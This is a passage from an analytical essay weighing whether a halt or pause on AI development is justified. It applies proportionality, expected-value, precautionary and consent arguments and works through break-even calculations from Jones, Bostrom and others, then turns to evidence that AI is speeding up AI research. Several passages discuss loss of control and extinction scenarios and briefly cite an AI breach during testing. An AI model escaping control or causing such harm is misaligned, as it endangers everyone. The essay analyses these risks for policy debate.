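A halt is suitable only if it would help prevent extinction. An American pause would fail this test if it only moved research to other countries. Even a worldwide treaty could have gaps. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that the agreement might not hold if someone developed a different approach to AI that needs far less computing power than today's.

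The same draft argues that no less drastic plan would work. Superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so enforcement has to be global. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so development has to stop well before that point. If only chips were limited, companies could still make progress through better algorithms.

Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on how we define the goal. A milder measure makes a harsher one unnecessary only if it would achieve the goal about as well. If the goal is to make extinction by AI impossible, no slowdown will ever be enough, and the harshest measure will always count as necessary. Outside evaluators and a slower pace might be enough if the goal is to reduce the risk to a level people would accept. Supporters of a halt therefore need to state and defend their goal before they claim that nothing milder would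 achieve it.

In *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)* (2012), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, calls balancing the most important step of the proportionality test. Many lawyers treat the earlier steps as formalities. The Israel Democracy Institute disputes this, citing Niels Petersen's finding that of the government actions judges struck down under the test from 1979 to 2012, only a third failed at the balancing step. The order of the steps matters for a halt to AI development because a ban that wouldn't work would fail the test before anyone weighed eight billion lives against the harm the ban would do, however great the danger.

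### Expected value

The standard way to weigh a possible catastrophe against a certain loss is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that AI will kill all eight billion people with probability *p* if development continues, and with probability *q* if governments impose a halt. The halt then saves 8 billion × (*p* − *q*) lives in expectation, and it is worthwhile if this benefit exceeds everything lost by halting. The benefit depends on how much the halt reduces the risk, so cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation, while leaving a 50% risk unchanged would save none.

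Some people think this formula gives too little weight to large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second is better on the formula because it has half as many expected deaths, but someone could reasonably prefer the first to avoid the larger disaster. Similarly, we might think the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths, because nobody would be left to recover. Anyone who thinks so should support a halt at a lower probability of extinction than the formula implies.

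Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has proposed that people name the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits. He calls this the Faust parameter and puts his own at 2%, partly because advanced AI might save us from other threats. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th. So the limit has to cover the whole course of AI development, across all companies.

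### Pascal's mugging

A well-known flaw of expected value is that a large enough stake can outweigh any improbability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days and lose only one, so he hands over the wallet. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a large enough gain or loss always decides the choice, however unlikely it is.

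An argument for halting AI doesn't make the same mistake if the probability of extinction is 10%, because we don't need an astronomical stake to take a one-in-ten chance of death seriously. The same is true at 1%. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Passengers who refuse aren't fanatics, because the risk to their own lives is reason enough, without multiplying it by eight billion. AI offers far more than five minutes, so some people might accept a 1% risk for it, as patients do when they agree to an operation. Others might refuse, but that would be an ordinary disagreement about whether the benefit is worth the risk.

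A one-in-a-million risk is harder to judge. Häggström calculates that a product with this chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he doesn't conclude from it alone that releasing the product would be wrong, because philosophers still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by vast losses. Even if we do multiply, a government that will spend $10 million to save a life should pay only up to $80 billion to remove the risk. That would buy a lot of safety testing, but probably wouldn't justify shutting down AI development worldwide. For a 1% risk, the same calculation gives $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

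If the risk of extinction from AI is only about one in a million, we can't be sure that a halt would reduce the overall risk of extinction. A halt might itself lead to extinction, perhaps by leaving people without an AI that could have stopped an engineered pandemic. Nobody knows whether the chance of that is above or below one in a million, so a halt might add as much risk as it removes. This objection is much harder to make against a 10% risk from AI, because living without advanced AI would have to be about as dangerous.

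The charge of fanaticism is much stronger against arguments that count future generations. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, which means that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to ten billion expected deaths. Estimates that include settling other galaxies are so large that even a probability of 10^-30 would mean trillions of expected deaths. If we took this reasoning literally, we could hardly cross a street, because doing so might start a chain of events ending in a global catastrophe. Häggström has some sympathy for such reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour, because the risk to people alive today is reason enough to act.

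A similar worry applies to individual campaigners. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing from the minuscule chance that an everyday act affects the future of humanity. Someone who gives up a career for a tiny chance of bringing about an AI treaty may seem to be falling for the same trick. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* includes the reply that such work is no stranger than voting in an election, which a single vote almost never decides. Governments don't need this defense, because a decision by the US or China could change the risk substantially.

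### Precaution when nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability, and the published estimates of extinction risk are too far apart to supply one. The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, is meant for such cases. Its weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*), bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who otherwise criticizes the principle, calls this version sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). It defeats the argument that governments must wait for proof that AI could kill everyone. But it covers only measures whose benefits justify their costs, and it doesn't favor a halt over better testing.

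The strong version of the precautionary principle treats uncertainty itself as a reason to act, and requires the people who create a danger to prove that their activity is safe. Häggström wants AI developers to bear this burden of proof, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify restrictions on AI. But a company that exposes people to a risk of death owes them a justification too.

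One way to assign the burden is to ask which mistake would do more harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than missed findings, but nobody would want that priority here, because a delayed flight is much better than a crash. In general, we should act as if a danger is real when the probability of missing it times the resulting harm exceeds the probability of a false alarm times the harm that would cause. With AI, a missed danger could lead to extinction, which gives developers a large share of the burden. But a needless halt would do far more harm than a delayed flight, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

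International law so far gives little support to the strong version of the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the extinction risk, and that it would be logical for developers to prove their products safe before selling them. But it acknowledges that the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. A rule about sales would also not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, for example to build its successor.

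Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that it forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both create risks. Continuing to develop AI might kill everyone, but halting it might leave diseases uncured or push the work into secret military programs. People who think the principle clearly favors a halt are overlooking the dangers of stopping.

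A narrower rule, called maximin, avoids this paralysis by favoring the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and the other will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option is the better choice, because its worst outcome is much milder and the extra $50 isn't worth the danger of being shot.

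Gardiner recommends this rule only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. We must have no reliable probabilities, we must care little about the gains we would give up, and the worst outcome of the riskier option must be unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster, writing about climate policy, says all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this. The realism requirement excludes Pascal's mugger, because nobody has any reason to believe in his magic powers. The AI incidents of 2026 make it harder to dismiss a loss of control in the same way, although the final steps to extinction remain untested.

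A halt meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is unacceptable, and we lack reliable probabilities, though some people think they can set rough bounds. But most people care a great deal about the benefits AI could bring. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban on all advanced AI, but less so for a pause, which delays the gains, or for a ban on superintelligence that leaves existing AI products alone.

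Maximin also cannot rank two options with the same worst case. Suppose enforcing a halt could realistically start a nuclear war that kills everyone. The rule would then treat halting and continuing as equally bad, even if one were a thousand times more likely to end in extinction. There may also be many catastrophes with unknown odds, and Sunstein notes that a society that spent heavily to eliminate each one could run out of money for disasters that are 90% likely.

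Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it." In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he also argues for extra caution because politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and help only in the distant future. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no one formula captures what careful people do. That seems right for AI, where Sunstein's more modest questions seem more useful than maximin itself: how much worse is the worst case than the other outcomes, and how much do we lose by avoiding it?

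### Keeping options open

Extinction is permanent, but a government can lift a pause. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators pay for an "option", meaning the ability to prevent a harm later, when the harm is irreversible and they don't know how likely or large it is. Anthropic's request for the ability to slow or pause development is close to this idea. A pause also keeps an option open, because people can still build superintelligence afterward.

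A pause can be better than either building now or never building if it reveals whether the system is safe. Suppose that a safe superintelligence is worth 100 points, extinction costs 1,000, and the chance of extinction is 10%. Building now has an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10, so never building, at 0, is better. Now suppose that a pause reduces the value of success to 95 but reveals whether the system is safe. We then build only in the 90% of cases where it is, for an expected value of 85.5. If the pause neither reveals anything nor makes the system safer, never building is still better than building, and we have gained nothing by waiting. A pause therefore needs a plan for learning something. Irving predicts that the basic disputes about AI will stay unresolved until it is too late. If that is right, a six-month pause probably would not settle them.

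Critics also doubt that governments would lift a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban that nobody chose. He compares people who might postpone the launch each time the date arrives to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even if everyone is consistent, because people who are healthy and not very old have a personal interest in waiting for a safer system. If such people always make the decision, each generation of leaders may have its own reason to delay.

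The risk of a halt becoming permanent depends on the kind of halt. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a tightly enforced global prohibition is most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere. The features that would make a halt effective would also make it harder to end. An expiry date would help, but it might arrive before anyone has solved alignment.

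A halt that lasts too long is a smaller mistake than extinction, because later governments could repeal it. But a pause isn't fully reversible. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and ending the pause would not bring back those whom a superintelligence could have saved.

### Who may decide for everyone?

The tests so far address whether a risk is worth taking, but not who may take it on other people's behalf. Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers believe we have a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm. The right can't be absolute, because driving a car or even throwing a party puts others at slight risk. So the size of the risk matters, as does what the people exposed to it get in return.

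Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström considers extending this requirement to AI but sees that it can't work the same way, because if each of eight billion people had a veto, nobody could ever build anything that affects the whole world. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

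That essay is a reply to Bostrom, who compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. The comparison is useful because it reminds us that people die without AI too. But a surgical patient chooses to take the risk, whereas developing superintelligence would impose it on everyone at once, including healthy children and people who had refused. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

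Polls give some idea of what people would agree to. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests that AI companies lack consent in the country where most of them are based. But people can agree with that statement and still oppose a particular halt, such as one that involves prison sentences or limits on computers. The figure also covers only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

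A halt would also take a choice away from someone with a fatal illness, who might gladly accept a 5% risk of extinction for a good chance that AI would lead to a cure. Governments already do something similar when they keep a new drug off the market until trials show that it is safe, even though some patients die waiting. Most people accept this, but a drug's manufacturer knows what evidence will get it approved. A ban that no evidence could lift would be harder to justify to the patient. However, neither she nor an AI company can take this risk without imposing it on everyone else, and her wish for a cure doesn't entitle her to do that.

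To apply any of these tests to an actual halt, we need to know what harms and benefits delay would bring, whether a halt would lower the risk of extinction, and whether a milder measure could lower it as much. We also need to decide how far governments may go to enforce a halt against people and countries that never agreed to it.

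## What would delay cost, and what would it gain?

About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.7%. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. Postponing it by a year would then mean about 60 million more deaths. If the delay cut the probability of extinction by 0.7 percentage points, it would also save about 60 million lives in expectation (0.7% of 8.2 billion). For people now alive, a year's delay therefore breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by about 0.7 points.

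The most generous assumption about AI is that it would end all deaths. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, 6 million people would die because of a year's delay, and cutting extinction risk by 0.07 percentage points would be enough to offset those deaths. The threshold is the same if AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending all deaths and would otherwise save nobody.

| Length of delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk if AI would end all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
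|---|---|---|
| Six months (the 2023 open letter) | 0.4 points | 0.04 points |
| One year | 0.7 points | 0.07 points |
| Two years (the most Amodei hopes to gain by pacing) | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Ten years | 7 points | 0.7 points |
| Thirty years (Yudkowsky's guess) | 22 points | 2.2 points |

A delay can't remove more risk than there is. If AI would end all deaths and we count only the lives of people now alive, a 5% risk of extinction could not justify a thirty-year halt, even if the halt made AI perfectly safe. Irving's estimate of 50% could justify it if the halt removed nearly half of that risk.

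Counting lives treats the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child as equal losses, but most people who die in a given year are old. If AI would have given each person who dies during a year's delay ten more years, the delay loses 600 million years of life. Extinction loses 328 billion if it takes 40 years from the average person, so the break-even falls to about 0.2 points. But if a superintelligence would let everyone live for 1,400 years, a grandmother who dies just before it arrives loses about as many years as a child it kills, and the break-even returns to 0.7 points.

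The break-even also varies widely around the average, because for each person it is roughly their own chance of dying during the delay. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. A patient with a 10% chance of dying this year would need a year's delay to cut the risk from AI by about 10 percentage points, well over a hundred times as much. He concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a government that gives priority to the worst off should delay less. He thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren also want their grandparents to live.

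### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examines how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the wealth AI might create. His answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma), the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much people consume.

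In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is roughly 6. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, and using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

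If γ is 1, that point comes after 40 years of using AI, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12% and they should never begin. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the useful result is how much the answer changes between them.

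His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10%, but there is some chance that everyone dies at the start. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

Under Jones's assumptions with γ = 2, welfare equals 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g), where 7 is the ceiling on yearly well-being, m is the death rate, and g is the growth rate. Welfare is 325 without AI and about 342 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare with AI rises to 458 and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

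| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Wealth alone justifies little extinction risk once γ reaches 2, even if AI makes everyone infinitely rich. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does, so the case for accepting a large risk rests mainly on medicine that lengthens life.

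These cut-offs compare using AI now with never using it, so they are not targets. If waiting would make AI safer, nobody should accept a 29% risk just because it is better than having no AI at all. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Under his welfare formula with γ = 2, postponing the faster growth by a year reduces welfare about as much as an extra 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk. If AI would also halve the death rate, the figure is about 0.65 points, close to the simple break-even. So the same assumptions that justify a 29% risk when the alternative is never using AI also favor waiting a year if that would lower the risk by one percentage point.

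*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds to Jones's model the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version gives a nonzero pause under some assumptions. Jones himself acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than his table allows.

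In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

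His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would still leave a risk of 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with other values, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

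Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so the 15.8% deserves little trust. Estimates of the value of a life have a firmer basis, and they make the economic cost of a halt look modest if the halt works. A cut in extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points would more than justify a recession that cost Americans a tenth of a year's output. People in poorer countries might reasonably decide otherwise, since they need the growth more.

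### How long should people now alive wait?

Bostrom starts with the same choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence would kill everyone with probability x and otherwise raise this to 1,400 years, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, the risk must be below 33%.

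He then lets people wait. The risk starts at p₀ and safety work shrinks it continuously at a rate r, while people die at a yearly rate m₀, which a successful launch would lower to m₁. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if the formula gives a negative number. This is a more exact version of the break-even calculation: keep waiting as long as the next year of safety work would remove more risk than the share of people who would die that year. The table shows the best delays if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

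| Risk if launched today | Years of life only | Future discounted by 3% a year | Life after launch also twice as good | Extra years also lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

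Fast safety progress shortens the best delay because the work is soon done. Very slow progress also shortens it, because waiting achieves little before most people now alive are dead. The best delay is longest when progress falls between these extremes and the initial risk is high. The paper gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, but a reader found that the formula gives 31.4. Even after the best delay, someone who starts from a 50% risk and uses the assumptions in the last column would launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

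One simplification makes delay look much more harmful than it is. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives the right life expectancy if people are equally likely to die at every age. But most people die old, and today's rate is 0.7%. His model has about 200 million people dying in the first year of delay, more than three times the real number. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, but correcting this one changes the advice. With today's rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to almost twelve years. With a rate of 1%, to allow for people getting older while they wait, it is still between eight and nine years. If we also discount the future and assume that life after launch is twice as good, the correction has a smaller effect, raising the best delay from zero to about two and a half years.

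### Why Bostrom wants the delay to come late

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks companies should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, then pause before using it fully. Until that system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which safety methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with the safety work. Progress on safety therefore speeds up at first, then slows once the easiest problems are solved.

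In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. The yearly rate rises to 70% for about four months after the system arrives and 25% for the following year, then falls to 5% and finally 2%. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. When Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan in both cases is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. He is therefore arguing both for a late pause and against the earlier slowdown that Amodei proposes.

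The case for a late pause depends on the 70% and 25% figures, which are assumptions. The model also includes only the danger from launching a system, and none from studying it. The breach of Hugging Face happened during a test, before anyone had decided on a release. If studying a dangerous system is dangerous, some of the safety work has to come before the system exists.

It is also hard to know when the late pause should begin. Bostrom declines to define precisely the system that would trigger it, and OpenAI's president said in September that Astra might count as artificial general intelligence. If it does, the pause may already be due, and Bostrom's advice would be close to that of people who want to stop now.

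It may be better to let test results determine when to launch than to fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds tests to his model that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone fails one time in five. Such tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they do expose very dangerous systems. In his scenarios, launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than a fixed date by less than 4%, and only if people are willing to act on a bad result.

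### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live, but hardly considers what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit made a similar point when Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Kulveit said that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand.

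Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue this is the correct moral view. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth working out on its own. That is a fair defense of the exercise, but Häggström complains that this kind of disclaimer lets Bostrom distance himself from the reckless policies his calculations favor. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison without the qualifications.

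Another reader tested the 97% figure with a bargain in which killing 97% of people would let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average lifespan would rise as much as in Bostrom's gamble, but almost everyone would find the bargain monstrous. Bostrom answered that he meant 97% only as the risk below which life expectancy rises, not as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people for a lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, and that the bargain leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both differences are real, but the gamble is worse in one way, because if it fails, everyone dies.

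Bostrom also assumes that everyone would get the longer lives. A reader pointed out that if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change. Others thought Bostrom neglected the chance of extending life without superintelligence. He models a sharp fall in deaths but doesn't estimate how likely one is. He does say that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer system might make sense.

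### Counting future generations

Counting people who are not yet born can change the answer completely. Bostrom recalls in a footnote that his paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and we count future people equally. Suppose civilization could last a billion years. Delaying its best period by a year would lose about a billionth of its total value, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

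The deaths of people now alive count for almost nothing in this calculation, but delay is still risky because something else might wipe us out while we wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that risk against the risk of launching AGI. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than that year's other dangers reduce the chance of reaching it. If the chance of extinction from all other causes were 0.1% a year, a year's delay would have to raise the chance of surviving the launch by about 0.1 percentage points to break even, a seventh of the figure for people now alive. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people would accept a higher risk.

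Jones seems to reach the opposite conclusion. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live for 200 years instead of 100. Jones gets this result because he assumes that people who turn AI down never find another way to live longer. If they could build a safe system a century later, nearly all future generations would still get their 200 years, and someone who cares about them should wait. So concern for the future supports a long delay, but not a permanent ban on AI that could be made safe.

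Most people care about future generations, but less than about the living. One of Bostrom's readers calculated how this would change the best delay. With a 20% risk and safety progress of 10% a year, people now alive do best with a delay of eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait eleven years, which would reduce the risk to about 6%. The reader kept Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, so the real sacrifice would be smaller.

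Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base their policies on an argument that counts all future people, because it would require reducing existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. It also seems enough to justify a short delay to AI. The interests of people now alive support a pause of a year or two that removes a few percentage points of risk, but a halt of several decades needs either a very high estimate of the risk or considerable concern for people not yet born.

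### Costs outside the models

In the models, AI delivers its medical and economic benefits at launch. In practice, new treatments need trials, and hospitals need time to adopt them, but postponing AI by a year would still postpone those treatments by a year. How much we would lose by waiting depends more on how much of the benefit requires a superintelligence. Companies could keep using existing AI for drug research under a ban on superintelligence, and perhaps under a pause on training larger models. Yudkowsky wants to shut down all large computing clusters, which would end much of that work too, so we would lose more from a year of his policy than from a year of either of the others.

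Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could also help protect us from other catastrophes, such as wars and new biological weapons. A long pause could leave the world with AI good enough to help terrorists design a virus but not good enough to stop them. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause length in his scenarios would shrink, in some cases from 1.3 years to a few months. But a misaligned superintelligence would offer no protection, so this argument against delay holds only to the extent that the system is safe.

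A halt could also concentrate power. Bostrom fears that enforcing one might require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism. He also warns that national security exemptions would move AI work into military programs with less openness and democratic oversight, and make it easier for someone to use AI to seize power. A reader replied that governments already control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without a global dictatorship, and that large data centers are no harder to control. This reply is reassuring about a ban limited to the largest projects, but less so if AI later runs on ordinary computers, because inspectors would then have to watch far more people.

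Power could also become concentrated without a halt. Another reader thought Bostrom had overlooked the possibility that a few powerful people make a superintelligence obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. That could be worse than death for the people they rule. None of the calculations includes this outcome, and solving alignment would not prevent it, since the system would be doing what its owners wanted. A delay would help only if governments used the time to decide who may control such a system.

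## Would a halt lower the risk, and would milder measures do?

A halt lowers the risk only if something else improves while capabilities stand still. Researchers might learn to control the systems that already exist, evaluators might get better at telling dangerous models from safe ones, and legislatures might pass laws to regulate what the companies have already built.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains the case for what he calls capability restraint. Companies build AI in generations, and each generation has to be safe before it helps build the next. If making a system safe takes longer than building it, people eventually lose control. AI can do much of the alignment research, but even that takes time. Carlsmith complains that opponents of restraint often avoid the question of what to do if humanity can survive some realistic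 scenarios only by slowing down. In his view, opposing restraint even then means accepting extinction in those scenarios. He expects the first few years of delay to help most.

### How fast the generations now follow each other

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research.

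The factor of two is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Still, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so it was not trying to confirm what it already believed.

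Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to research labor. Models improve because companies use more training compute and find better methods. If better methods used to supply half of all progress and growth in compute hasn't sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computer experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output without more computers takes nine times as much research labor, because output grows with the square root of labor. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

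Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is much less sure that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Researchers have doubled their pace without running out of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but they could still run short later.

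Even without an explosion, AI progress is now twice as fast, so a year of safety research has to deal with as much new capability as two years brought before. A one-year halt would therefore hold back about twice as much progress as it would have in 2024.

### Would China and less careful developers catch up?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made an early case against halting in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries. The least cautious researchers would move to countries without a pause, where development would continue, and the countries that had paused would lose their influence over it.

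A year earlier, Katja Grace of AI Impacts had questioned the idea that an AI race is unavoidable, in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She argued that nobody benefits from being the first to build an AI that kills them. She also pointed out that countries have held back other technologies, including human cloning, despite their likely value.

Carlsmith works through the incentives with an example. A country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10%. The country's best choice also depends on how much it cares about winning. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 100 points, a world that its rival leads at 50, and extinction at 0. If both go slowly and survive, the resulting world is worth 75 points to it. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The country's expected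 scores are as follows.

| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Country rushes | 35 | 50 |
| Country goes slowly | 20 | 67.5 |

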